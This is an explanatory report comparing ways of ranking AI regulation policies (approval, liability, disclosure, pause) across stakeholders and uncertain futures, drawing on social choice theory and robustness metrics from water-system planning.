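The law's rate is 200 times the rate at the start of the rubric's level 5, which could change a ranking. Suppose one policy would prevent 1,000 deaths and another would prevent $1 billion of fraud. At the rubric's rate of $100,000 per death, the deaths come to $100 million, so preventing the fraud looks better. At the law's rate of $20 million per death, they come to $20 billion, so preventing the deaths looks far better. The policies are equal at $1 million per death.

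These rates are only rough evidence of what anybody thinks a life is worth. Either trigger is enough under each document, but that doesn't mean the two are equally bad. SB 53's thresholds determine which risks developers must manage, and a legislature might pick round numbers because they are easy to apply. The law also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, although at $20 million per person it would amount to $1.7 billion. The $20 million rate also covers serious injuries, so it isn't the value of a death alone.

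The way the rates changed is another reason for caution. California halved the number of victims but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the implied rate. After their pilot test, the Delphi researchers changed the financial threshold for level 5 for a reason unrelated to the value of a life, and this raised the rubric's rate tenfold. Better evidence would come from asking stakeholders to choose between a policy that saves lives and one that saves money, and varying the amounts until they are indifferent.

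### When one loss is infinite

Some stakeholders would refuse to name any amount for human extinction. Suppose C assigns it an infinite loss, and in future 2 everyone dies under every policy except the pause. The other three policies then have infinite regret, so the pause, with 75, wins no matter what H and G think. If everyone dies under all four policies, C's regret is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Weighting losses by probability doesn't help, because a 1% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 99% chance. Normalizing fails too, because C's range and variance are infinite.

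A very large finite loss causes much of the same trouble. Suppose C assigns extinction a loss of *M* points, and its probability in future 2 is 1% under the pause, 2% under approval, 3% under liability and 4% under disclosure. Suppose also that C counts no other loss in that future. Approval's regret for C is then 1% of *M*. Once *M* exceeds 7,500, that regret is above 75 and the pause wins, although the probability of extinction is only one percentage point lower under the pause than under approval.

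One reply is to cap C's losses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. Someone who gave this theory a 0.0001% chance of being correct would almost never be allowed to lie, even to save billions of people, if this theory and its rival valued a life equally. They call such a theory "fanatical" and suggest that equalizing the theories' variances would limit its influence. A cap on C's losses would do something similar. But C can object that a cap misrepresents C's view. Somebody also has to choose the cap, and in the example above, raising it from 5,000 to 10,000 changes the top-ranked policy from approval to the pause.

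Lexical priority preserves C's view and avoids subtracting infinities. The analyst ranks policies by their probability of extinction and uses the other losses only to break ties. But exact ties are rare, so H's and G's losses would almost never affect the ranking. Treating small differences as ties brings back cycles. Suppose differences under one percentage point don't count, and three policies have extinction risks of 1%, 1.6% and 2.2%. The second ties with both the first and the third, but the first beats the third. H's other losses could then favour the third over the second and the second over the first. Lexical priority also allows only one first priority, so if H gives violations of basic rights the same absolute status that C gives extinction, the analyst has to put one of them second.

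The remaining reply is to refuse to compare the losses. The philosopher John Broome, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, thinks the units of most theories of value cannot be converted into one another. An analyst who agrees can still use dominance, which eliminates none of the four policies, or the domain criterion, which counts an infinite loss as one failed case. The domain criterion keeps the arithmetic finite by treating extinction like any other unacceptable outcome, but C denies that it is like the others. A government that refuses to compare losses still has to choose a policy. If it chooses approval when it believes a pause would make extinction less likely, it has put a finite limit on how much that reduction in risk counts.

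## How should results be combined across stakeholders?

Even if C, H and G agreed on what a point of loss is worth, a planner would still have to combine their results into one ranking. There are several ways to do this, and the planner can do it early or late in the calculation.

### Why the order of steps matters

So far, the minimax regret calculation has kept the stakeholders separate until the last step. An analyst might instead average the three stakeholders' losses from each policy in each future and treat the result as one person's loss. In future 1, the averages are 18.3 for liability, 21.7 for disclosure, 28.3 for approval and 41.7 for the pause. In future 2, they are 40 for the pause, 41.7 for liability, 43.3 for approval and 53.3 for disclosure. Liability has the lowest average in future 1 and is only 1.7 above the lowest in future 2, so its largest regret is 1.7 and it ranks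 first. The table compares this method with others that take the same steps in a different order.

| Steps (illustration only) | Approval | Liability | Disclosure | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest regret over all stakeholders and futures | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Average losses over stakeholders, then take the largest regret over futures | 10 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Average regrets over stakeholders, then take the largest over futures | 20 | 18.3 | 30 | 31.7 |
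| Take each stakeholder's largest regret, then average | 26.7 | 21.7 | 30 | 31.7 |
| Average losses over futures, then take the largest regret over stakeholders | 22.5 | 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 |

The liability policy ranks first whenever the analyst averages over people, but the approval policy ranks narrowly first when the analyst averages over futures. Regrets are much smaller when the analyst averages people's losses before calculating regret, because each policy is then compared with the one that is best for the group. Averaging individual regrets compares each person's result with that person's own favourite policy, and no policy is everyone's favourite.

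Liability's score of 1.7 hides a large loss for C. In future 2, C loses 45 points more under liability than under the pause, while H loses 10 fewer and G loses 30 fewer, for a net difference of 5 points, or 1.7 per person. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the same problem in software that searches for solutions for several parties at once, such as drone routes that suit both a safety regulator and a commercial operator. In one of their test problems, two parties choose points on a plane, and each wants to be close to two targets of its own. One set of points is close to the first party's ideal and far from the second's, while another set is a compromise. They warn that an average can give these two sets similar scores.

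The order doesn't matter if the analyst averages over both people and futures. As *Assessing risky social situations* points out, the sum of people's expected utilities equals the expected value of their summed utilities. The order also doesn't matter under Wald's rule, because the largest loss in the table is the same whether one searches by row or by column. But *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) cites a theorem, due in part to Mongin and Pivato (2015), that only utilitarian addition makes the two orders always agree. The theorem requires that an improvement anywhere in the table count for something, which isn't true under Wald's rule because it depends only on the worst entry. A planner who wants to be cautious about futures but add up losses across people therefore has to choose an order and justify it.

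### Weights, the worst-off and vetoes

The simplest change to an average is to give some stakeholders more weight. Suppose the analyst gives C some weight, splits the rest equally between H and G, takes the weighted average of the losses in each future, and ranks policies by their largest regret. Liability ranks first while C's weight is below about 43%, approval between 43% and 60%, and the pause above 60%. Giving C a weight of 60% has the same effect as counting each of C's points three times. The same weight could reflect a belief that C's losses are worse or a decision to give C more influence, so a planner who publishes weights should explain which they represent.

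Another approach is to judge each policy only by the loss to its worst-off stakeholder. The philosopher John Rawls defended a rule of this kind for judging a society's basic institutions. In the illustration, the largest loss anyone suffers in future 1 is 25 under liability, 45 under approval, 50 under disclosure and 80 under the pause. In future 2 it is 50 under approval, 60 under the pause, 65 under liability and 80 under disclosure. Liability is therefore best in future 1 and approval in future 2. Losses to everyone else don't count, so approval's scores would not change if G's losses under it fell from 35 to 0.

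Giving every stakeholder a veto protects each of them, but it also means that whichever of the four policies is adopted first will stay in place. If disclosure is the law, G will block a change to any of the other three. If the pause is the law, C will block any change, and if liability is the law, H will. If approval is the law, C will block liability, G will block the pause, and both C and H will block disclosure.

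A planner can also count the stakeholders who find a policy acceptable in both futures. This works like approval voting. With all thresholds at 50, the approval policy satisfies all three stakeholders, liability and the pause satisfy two each, and disclosure satisfies only G. With thresholds at 40, liability and the pause satisfy two each and the other policies satisfy one each. The earlier count of separate cases ranked liability above the pause at 40 because it included C's acceptable loss under liability in future 1. That case doesn't count here because C finds liability acceptable only in that future.

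The last option is to publish the Pareto set with a separate score for each stakeholder and no overall ranking. Here, each score is a policy's largest regret for that stakeholder.

| Policy (illustration only) | C | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Liability for present harms | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| Disclosure | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | 20 | 75 |

A legislator can see from this table that approval spreads regret evenly and that liability puts most of it on C. Modellers can make the same kind of table for whole worldviews, which include beliefs about facts. But this table doesn't tell the legislator which policy to choose, and it would be hard to read with forty policies and a dozen stakeholders.

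### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem shows that any procedure that uses only people's rankings of three or more options must break at least one of Arrow's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes the consequences of giving up each one.

Majority voting on each pair of policies doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. In the illustration it does, and liability beats each of the other policies by two votes to one. But suppose G comes to prefer approval to liability, perhaps because a licence is more predictable than a lawsuit. A majority (C and H) then prefers the pause to approval, another (C and G) prefers approval to liability, and a third (H and G) prefers liability to the pause. Whoever sets the order of the votes can now decide the outcome. A legislature that votes first on the pause against approval, and then puts the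 winner against liability, ends up with liability. If it starts with approval against liability, it ends up with the pause.

The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it, violates the condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. With four points for first place and one for last, liability gets 9, the pause 8, approval 7 and disclosure 6. If C moves liability from third place to last, liability and the pause tie at 8, even though C ranked the pause above liability both before and after the move and nobody else's ranking changed.

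Asking for slightly less consistency doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied procedures whose strict preferences never form a cycle but whose ties can be inconsistent, so that X ties with Y and Y with Z while X beats Z. He showed that any such procedure that meets Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. If all three stakeholders belong to that group, every pair of policies in the illustration ties, because at least one of them objects to each change.

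A more hopeful option is to stop requiring a procedure to handle every possible set of preferences. Suppose people agree on how to order the policies along a line, for example from least to most restrictive, and each person likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that, with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. If the line runs from disclosure through liability and approval to the pause, C and G already fit this pattern, and H would too if H preferred approval to the pause. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to this pattern. Discussion seems less likely to work when stakeholders disagree about what the line should measure.

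Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages, worst-off rules or minimax regret, because they compare losses between people. Counting satisfied stakeholders is a borderline case. Grades such as "acceptable" carry more information than a ranking, and some procedures that use grades meet all of Arrow's conditions in an adapted form. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that grading "changes the nature of voting". However, if people may apply very different standards when they grade, the extra information is lost and a closely related theorem applies. This is a real risk when C uses "unacceptable" for extinction and H uses it for unlawful discrimination.

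### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is an argument for adding up losses. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that the overall value of a prospect is a weighted sum of the expected utilities it gives to each person, provided three assumptions hold. The first two are that each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory and that the overall evaluation does too. The third, called ex ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

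Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the main step with fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. One coin toss gives both of them the fruit they want or both of them a coconut. A different coin toss decides which of them gets the fruit and which gets the coconut. Each person has an even chance of the wanted fruit either way, so by the third assumption the two tosses are equally good. If the value of two coconuts is zero, then

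½ V(both get their fruit) = ½ V(only Ann does) + ½ V(only Bob does)

Doubling each side shows that the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each.

The theorem therefore supports averaging stakeholders' losses, but it doesn't show that they should be weighted equally. It also applies only if the loss numbers reflect the gambles each stakeholder would accept. Sen and the economist John Weymark object that such numbers may not measure how well off people are. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" probably had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is mostly about words.

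Greaves notes that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to deny the third assumption. The coin tosses illustrate this, since the second always leaves one person better off than the other and the first never does. A rule that protects the worst-off person in each future violates the assumption. Suppose one policy imposes a loss of 60 on either C or H, with even chances, and no loss on the other, while a second policy imposes a certain loss of 40 on each. Both people prefer the first policy because their expected loss is only 30, but the rule picks the second because nobody then loses more than 40.

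The table summarises how the two theorems apply to each method.

| Method | Arrow's theorem | Harsanyi's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Applies, and cycles are possible | Cycles break expected utility theory |
| Average loss, with any weights | Avoided by comparing sizes of loss between people | Supports it if everyone shares the same probabilities |
| Worst-off stakeholder in each future | Avoided by comparing levels of loss between people | The rule can overrule a unanimous preference |
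| Minimax regret | Avoided by comparing sizes of regret between people | The rule breaks expected utility theory |
| Counting satisfied stakeholders | Avoided only if "acceptable" means much the same to everyone | The rule can overrule a unanimous preference |
| Veto, or the Pareto set alone | Avoided by giving up a full, consistent ranking | Expected utility theory requires a full ranking |

The condition about shared probabilities is a serious restriction for AI policy. Hayashi and Lombardi retell an example in which Amy and Bob both want to fight a duel because each is sure of winning. Ex ante Pareto ranks the duel above no duel, although one of them must be wrong. A law that imposes a pause only if tests show that AI is hard to control could win support in the same way. C might back it because C expects the tests to trigger the pause, and G because G expects that they never will. One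 remedy that Hayashi and Lombardi discuss is to respect unanimity only when everyone would still prefer the policy whichever person's probabilities they all used.

Letting people be vague about probabilities doesn't solve the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) models people who consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. The planner can be equally vague, but a planner who respects every unanimous preference must still give at least one person no weight, unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible. If C's most plausible chance that AI is hard to control is 21% and G's is 20%, such a planner must ignore one of them. The result assumes that for each person, there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. People will rarely agree so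 exactly under deep uncertainty, so in practice a planner who wants to count everyone has to overrule some unanimous preferences.

### Who gets counted

Each of these methods depends on who is on the list of stakeholders. Suppose three organisations that share G's loss definition each ask for a place, so the analyst enters G's columns three times. Disclosure now has the lowest average loss at 27.5, followed by liability at 29.0, approval at 35.5 and the pause at 52.5. When each stakeholder was entered once, liability had the lowest at 30 and disclosure had 37.5. The minimax regret ranking doesn't change.

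Whether the change in the average is a fault depends on who the three organisations are. If they represent three times as many people as C or H, a method that ignored how many people they represent would be hard to defend in a democracy. If one company funds all three, the company gains influence over the average by setting up extra groups.

Minimax regret has the opposite weakness, because one person with extreme views can change the ranking. Suppose X regards any legal restriction on developers beyond disclosure as close to tyranny, and in both futures assigns losses of 0 to disclosure, 90 to liability and 100 to approval and the pause. Disclosure then moves from third place to first, with a largest regret of 60, against 90 for liability and 100 for approval and the pause. The same would happen if X joined thirty other people, ten with each of the original loss definitions. Ranking that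 group's results by average loss would still put liability first, at 31.9, against 36.3 for disclosure.

An analyst can reduce both problems by listing each distinct loss definition once and weighting it by the number of people who hold it. But someone then has to decide when two definitions are distinct, and plain minimax regret doesn't use the weights.

### Are other people's values like uncertain futures?

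Minimax regret treats stakeholders and futures alike, as parts of a case that might turn out badly. The idea comes from research on automated assistants. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes a system that must choose for a user without knowing the user's utility function, and that applies minimax regret to all the functions the user might have. This makes sense because the user has one utility function, and the system could narrow down the possibilities by asking more questions.

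None of C, H and G has to be correct, as with the rival probabilities that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, because they are not three guesses about the same person. Advanced AI will prove either easy or hard to control, and people may eventually find out which. A dispute about whether discrimination is worse than delay need not be settled in this way.

The comparison also fails because only one future happens, and the regrets of C, H and G in that future all happen together. In future 1, approval's regrets add up to 55 and liability's to 25, but the rule uses only the largest single regret. Taking the largest regret is a reasonable way to guard against an unknown future, but doing so across people needs a separate justification, such as the view that nobody should bear a very large sacrifice for the sake of others. Someone who rejects that view could still add up people's losses in each future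 and then apply minimax regret across futures, which puts liability first.

Harms also differ in whether a government can compensate for them. It can pay the people whom a policy harms, for instance by funding research that a pause would delay, but it can't compensate people who would have lived in a future that didn't happen.

### Parliaments, bargains and losers

The comparison with futures works better under moral uncertainty, when a single official is unsure which loss definition is right. One proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of an option's value under each moral view, weighted by the probability that the view is correct. Suppose the official thinks the two futures are equally likely and gives C's view a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. Liability then comes first with an expected loss of 31.9, followed by approval with 33.1. If C's view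 has a probability of 60% and the others 20% each, the pause comes first with 29.5. Approval never comes first while H's and G's views have equal probabilities, even though it is the compromise chosen under minimax regret. The method also needs a common scale, which is hard to justify for the reasons given in the previous section.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2009. Each moral view is given delegates in proportion to the probability that it is correct, and the delegates negotiate and vote. To stop a majority from ignoring everyone else, the delegates bargain as though an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. The main advantage is that delegates can trade across issues. C's delegates might support H on hiring software in return for H's support on approving new models. A table that ranks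 one set of policies at a time doesn't allow such trades. Real stakeholders could also hold a parliament, with seats in proportion to the number of people they represent, but someone would have to allocate the seats.

Bargaining theory gives a more exact rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, of choosing the option that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get if talks failed. Zhao and colleagues base their measure of fairness on this product, which favours balanced gains because one party's tiny gain makes the product small. The rule also needs no common scale, because if C doubled every loss, every product would double and the ranking would stay the same.

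The result then depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose failed talks would leave C, H and G with average losses of 50, 60 and 40. Averaged over the two futures, liability reduces these losses by 12.5, 35 and 12.5. The product of these reductions is about 5,469, so liability wins over approval (about 1,563) and disclosure (about 688). G would reject the pause because it is worse for G than no deal. If C expected a loss of 38 without a deal, liability's product would fall to 219 and approval would win with 813. If G expected a loss of only 10, G would refuse all four policies. An AI company that is happy with no regulation is in a similar position, so bargaining tends to favor those who already benefit from the status quo.

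Every policy in the illustration leaves somebody with a regret of at least 30, so in one sense some values have to lose, but losing after a fair count is different from not being counted. Some exclusions are easy to accept. Harsanyi left out preferences based on sadism or envy, and few people would count a fraudster's lost income as a harm of AI regulation. There is no similar reason to exclude C, H or G, and excluding one of them can change which policy ranks first. Under minimax regret, the pause ranks first if the planner leaves out G, and liability ranks first if the planner leaves out C.

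## How often do the metrics disagree, and why?

In the illustration, approval ranks first under minimax regret and liability ranks first under average loss. Under the domain criterion, approval, liability or disclosure can rank first, depending on the threshold. Water planners have had the same problem with reservoirs and flood defences, and some have measured how often two robustness metrics rank a pair of options differently.

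### Three steps in every metric

In their 2018 work, McPhail and colleagues showed that the common metrics are all built from the same three steps. The analyst starts with one option's results in every future and then does the following:

- Transform: keep each result as it is, turn it into regret, or record only whether it meets a threshold.
- Select: decide which of the transformed results count, such as the worst one, the best one or all of them.
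- Summarize: reduce the selected results to one number, for example by averaging them or measuring their spread. If only one result is left, this step changes nothing.

The table applies this account to losses.

| Metric | Transform | Select | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss (Wald's rule) | Keep each loss | Worst | – |
| Smallest loss | Keep each loss | Best | – |
| Average loss | Keep each loss | All | Average |
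| Minimax regret | Regret | Worst | – |
| 90th percentile of regret | Regret | One near the worst | – |
| Undesirable deviations | Distance from the option's own median | Worse half | Sum |
| Domain criterion | Pass or fail | All | Average |

McPhail and colleagues expected two metrics to agree more often when their steps were similar and when one option consistently beat the other across the futures. They expected low agreement if neither condition held, and anything from low to high agreement if only one did.

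They also say that if one option does better than another in every future, all metrics will rank the pair the same way. That is true of the domain criterion and minimax regret, apart from ties, but not of every metric they study. The undesirable deviations metric adds up how far an option's worse-than-median results fall short of its median. Approval's median loss in the illustration is 40, and its losses above that are 45, 45 and 50, so it scores 20. A policy that gave every stakeholder a loss of 100 in every future would score 0, because its results never fall below its median. The metric would rank that policy above approval, even though approval does better in every future.

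### Agreement in three water systems

To test these expectations, McPhail and colleagues compared ten metrics on three cases. In Adelaide, Australia, they tested 72 plans for adding to the city's water supply with desalination plants, stormwater schemes and rainwater tanks, each in 125 futures. At Lake Como in Italy, they tested 19 water-release rules in 28 climate futures. The third case was a model river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 flood protection plans and 3,000 futures.

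They then took every pair of options and checked whether two metrics ranked them in the same order. A score of 100% means the metrics ranked all the options identically, and 0% means one ranking was the reverse of the other. The table shows six of the 45 pairs of metrics. Peakedness describes how tightly an option's results cluster around the middle.

| Metrics compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Model river, damage | Model river, casualties |
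|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and 90th percentile of regret | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Minimax regret and average result | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Minimax regret and worst result | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst result and best result | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |
| Minimax regret and peakedness | 11% | 50% | 23% | 40% | 51% |

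The summarizing step affected agreement the most. Metrics that end with a single result, a sum or an average usually agreed with each other, even when one used regret and the other did not. Metrics that end with a measure of the distribution's shape, such as peakedness, usually disagreed with the rest. Minimax regret and the average result agreed on at least 89% of pairs in every column, so choosing between them for a water system may not matter much.

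Ties may explain much of the disagreement between minimax regret and Wald's rule for Adelaide, where the two agreed on only 46% of pairs. Performance there meant the share of years in which supply met demand, and many of the plans scored 0% in their worst future. Wald's rule ranks all of those plans equal, while minimax regret separates them, and the researchers count a pair as agreed only if both metrics tie it or both put the same option ahead. If 53 of the 72 plans had tied at zero, those ties alone would account for the 54% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed. Wald's rule did not agree with any other metric on more than 51% of Adelaide's pairs, which fits this explanation.

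Ties don't explain the 6% agreement for irrigation at Lake Como as easily, because the same two metrics agreed on 97% of pairs for flooding. For irrigation, they agreed on only about ten of the 171 pairs that 19 rules produce. McPhail and colleagues attribute the difference to snow. The climate futures consistently have less snow and meltwater, which makes it hard to fill the lake for the summer, but the timing varies from one future to another. The release rules respond differently, so some have much longer tails of bad results than others. Undesirable deviations measures that tail against each rule's own median and doesn't account for how good that median is.

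Two metrics can agree on a high percentage of pairs and still disagree about which option is best. Adelaide's 72 plans make 2,556 pairs, so 95% agreement still leaves about 128 pairs in dispute, and those could be near the top of the ranking or the bottom. In the illustration, minimax regret and average loss agree on five of the six pairs (83%), but they rank approval and liability differently, and that pair decides the winner.

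Including bad policies also raises the percentage of agreement. In the illustration, minimax regret and the domain criterion at a threshold of 40 agree on only two of the six pairs. Adding the policy with a loss of 100 everywhere would make ten pairs. Both metrics would rank that policy last, so agreement would rise from 33% to 60%, even though they would still disagree on the same four pairs.

McPhail and colleagues describe the three steps of the domain criterion but do not include it among the ten metrics they test, so their results don't show how often regret and satisficing agree. They also test only one measure of performance at a time, so none of the percentages covers a case in which people disagree about what good performance is.

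### Regret against thresholds

Other studies have compared regret with satisficing, though with fewer metrics. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) applied two regret metrics and two satisficing metrics to water supply plans for the Research Triangle, a group of cities in North Carolina. The regret metrics tended to agree with each other, but the plan that ranked most robust under one of them was among the least robust under a satisficing metric.

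Herman and colleagues concluded that some common definitions of robustness can have undesired consequences when planners use them to rank options. They recommended a satisficing measure with several requirements, which analysts should carefully elicit from stakeholders. That recommendation comes from one region, where water utilities can state fairly clear performance requirements. It is less clearly suited to AI policy, where stakeholders may not have decided how much discrimination or delay they would tolerate.

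On the Colorado River, relying on one metric could lead planners to a policy they would not have wanted. The river serves roughly 40 million people, and the US Bureau of Reclamation needed to replace its rules for cutting deliveries when Lake Mead runs low, which were due to expire at the end of 2025. According to *Colorado River Basin Robustness Analysis Web Application* (2021), researchers simulated 463 policies for the lake in 500 futures each and calculated eight classes of metric. In *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, Bonham and colleagues (2023) found that choosing a policy by fixed performance requirements and a single type of metric led to severe shortages that the requirements had not revealed. They then chose four policies using several metrics and objectives together.

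The metrics sometimes agree. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lempert and a co-author in which maximizing expected utility, a precautionary approach and a regret-based measure of robustness gave similar results.

### Changing the futures instead of the metric

A ranking also depends on which futures the analyst includes. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested this on the polluted lake that Singh and colleagues used. They grouped 18,000 futures into 300 sets and scored 4,611 pollution strategies with 11 metrics, this time including the domain criterion. Some sets clustered around four contrasting stories about the future, some ran from the best conditions to the worst, and some covered the whole range evenly.

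The choice of the set of futures often changed a strategy's score by more than 10%, but it usually had little effect on the ranking. A harsher set tends to lower every strategy's score, which can leave their order unchanged. The exceptions were mostly metrics that depend on the shape of the distribution, including undesirable deviations and peakedness. Ranking strategies by their best result was also unstable on one measure, because almost every strategy kept the lake clean all the time in some future, so many strategies tied and small changes broke the ties.

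McPhail and colleagues say these results are likely specific to the lake. They cite an earlier experiment on airport planning in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, and worse when they covered a wide range. The British electricity recommendation was also sensitive to the choice of futures, since it depended on two extreme scenarios.

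How planners find their options can matter too. Most studies find the best option for each future separately and then test how robust those options are. The alternative is to search directly for options that score well on a robustness metric. Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues compared the two approaches on two real water systems in *Solving the robustness puzzle* (2025). When the futures covered a wide range, the choice of approach could greatly affect robustness and performance, but how much depended on the metric.

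The steadiness of the lake rankings is only partly reassuring for AI policy. Adding harsher climate assumptions makes nearly every strategy perform worse, whereas adding a stakeholder like G reverses the order of disclosure and the pause. As the previous section showed, leaving out one stakeholder can change the winner under minimax regret.

### The rankings side by side

The next table shows the main rankings from the illustration and adds rankings by average loss and largest loss. Lower scores are better, except for counts of passes or wins.

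| Rule (illustration only) | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Largest loss | Approval 50, liability 65, disclosure and pause 80 |
| Largest regret | Approval 30, liability 45, disclosure 60, pause 75 |
| Average loss | Liability 30.0, approval 35.8, disclosure 37.5, pause 40.8 |
| Cases passed, thresholds at 20 | Disclosure 3, liability and pause 2, approval 1 |
| Cases passed, thresholds at 40 | Liability 5, pause 4, approval and disclosure 3 |
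| Cases passed, thresholds at 50 | Approval 6, liability 5, disclosure and pause 4 |
| Largest regret, C's points counted four times | Pause 75, approval 100, liability 180, disclosure 240 |
| Largest regret, equal ranges | Liability 0.60, approval 0.625, disclosure 0.80, pause 1.00 |
| Losses averaged over stakeholders, then largest regret over futures | Liability 1.7, approval 10, disclosure 13.3, pause 23.3 |
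| Majority votes won against the other three | Liability 3, pause 2, approval 1, disclosure 0 |

Each of the four policies comes first in at least one row. The three-step account helps to explain why.

**Turning losses into regret.** Largest loss and largest regret differ only in whether losses are first turned into regret. Here, that step changes the ranking only by breaking the tie between disclosure and the pause. Both have a largest loss of 80, but more of disclosure's loss was unavoidable, so its largest regret is smaller.

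**Using every case instead of the worst.** Average regret and average loss rank the policies in the same order, so the difference between the largest-regret and average-loss rankings comes from averaging all the cases instead of taking only the worst. This swaps approval and liability. Liability does badly only in C2, and largest regret ignores its good results in the other five cases. Ranking policies by their best case would put liability last, because its smallest loss is 10 and every other policy's is 5.

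Average loss and the domain criterion select and summarize in the same way, so they differ only in the transforming step, where the domain criterion replaces losses with passes and failures. At a threshold of 40, the pause rises from last place to second because it fails fewer cases than approval does, though by wider margins. At 20, disclosure ranks first because it has three good cases, and at 50, approval does because it has no very bad ones.

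Moving the threshold changes the ranking more than switching from regret to satisficing does. Minimax regret agrees with the domain criterion at 50 on five of the six pairs. The domain criterion at 20 agrees with the domain criterion at 50 on none of them. The two thresholds give opposite orders for four pairs, and each gives a tie in one of the other two. In this table, the transforming step can matter more than the summarizing step, which McPhail and colleagues found mattered most in a test without thresholds.

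**Changing the scale.** The two rows that rescale losses differ from plain minimax regret because rescaling requires deciding how much one person's unit is worth in another's. The three steps do not include this choice because McPhail and colleagues designed them for a single measure of performance, such as the share of years with enough water.

**Combining stakeholders.** Averaging losses over stakeholders before calculating regret also swaps approval and liability in the ranking. This is much like using every case instead of the worst, except that it averages over people and still uses the worse future. Majority voting is more like a transformation because it replaces each loss with a place in a stakeholder's order. C's loss of 65 under liability then counts only as a third place. The pause comes second because C ranks it first, H ranks it second, and G's loss of 80 counts only as a last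 place.

If we leave out the strict threshold of 20 and the row that gives C's points extra weight, approval never ranks below disclosure, and liability never ranks below disclosure or the pause. The order of approval and liability changes most often. The pause ranks above approval and disclosure when the analyst counts passes at 40 or majority votes.

C, H and G do not all agree on the order of any two of the four policies, so an analyst who uses minimax regret and can choose the scales freely can reverse any pair by making one stakeholder's points large enough. The slow, badly run approval scheme from the first section never ranks above the better-run one, which dominates it, although a lenient or very strict threshold can make them tie. No other order holds throughout the table.

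### Choosing a metric

One way to handle the disagreement is to match the metric to the decision. McPhail and colleagues suggest regret when the main worry is spending too much on something that turns out to be unnecessary, and more cautious metrics when failure would be severe. In AI policy, G worries that a pause will prove unnecessary and C worries about a severe failure, so their disagreement about harm becomes a disagreement about which metric to use.

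Two of McPhail's co-authors had already compared five classic rules, including minimax regret, at Lake Como. They warned that choosing a metric that doesn't fit the decision-maker's real preferences can make the system look worse than it is. McPhail and several colleagues later wrote a questionnaire, published in 2021, that recommends a metric based on a planner's answers. The questions include whether a meaningful threshold exists and whether it matters more to limit the size of failures or to have acceptable results in as many futures as possible.

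Bonham and colleagues object to choosing the metric in advance because people often don't understand what their preferences imply until they see the results. They cite a workshop in which seven of nine water managers chose different policies when they saw the tradeoffs among four objectives instead of two. Their web application shows more than 50 combinations of metric and objective, and users decide which ones matter as they explore.

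That approach suits people who are still working out what they want. It is riskier among opponents, who could use the table above to argue for whichever row favours their policy. Committing to a metric beforehand prevents this, but the stakeholders must then accept a ranking that may surprise all of them.

Another option is to use several metrics and look for what the resulting policies have in common. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, designed policies for Europe's energy transition with five different metrics. The metric that considered only the worst case produced a policy that made that case as good as possible but did poorly across the other futures. Nearly all the policies called for closing fossil-fuel plants aggressively, which gave planners a reason to include that measure whichever metric they preferred. The study left out regret and satisficing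 metrics, which might have produced policies with less in common.

### One choice for several criteria

Planners can also search for an option that does fairly well on every criterion. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, tried this with a seller who must set a price without knowing how much buyers are willing to pay. They used three criteria:

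- the revenue in the worst case;
- the largest regret, measured against what the seller could have earned with full knowledge;
- the smallest ratio of actual revenue to that ideal revenue.

A pricing rule designed for one criterion could do badly on the others. Suppose the seller knows only the average and the maximum that buyers might pay. The rule that minimizes the largest regret could then achieve as little as 45% of the best possible worst-case revenue and 44% of the best possible ratio. Across all three criteria, the rule designed for revenue guaranteed 58% of the best achievable score, the rule for regret 44%, and the rule for ratio 68%.

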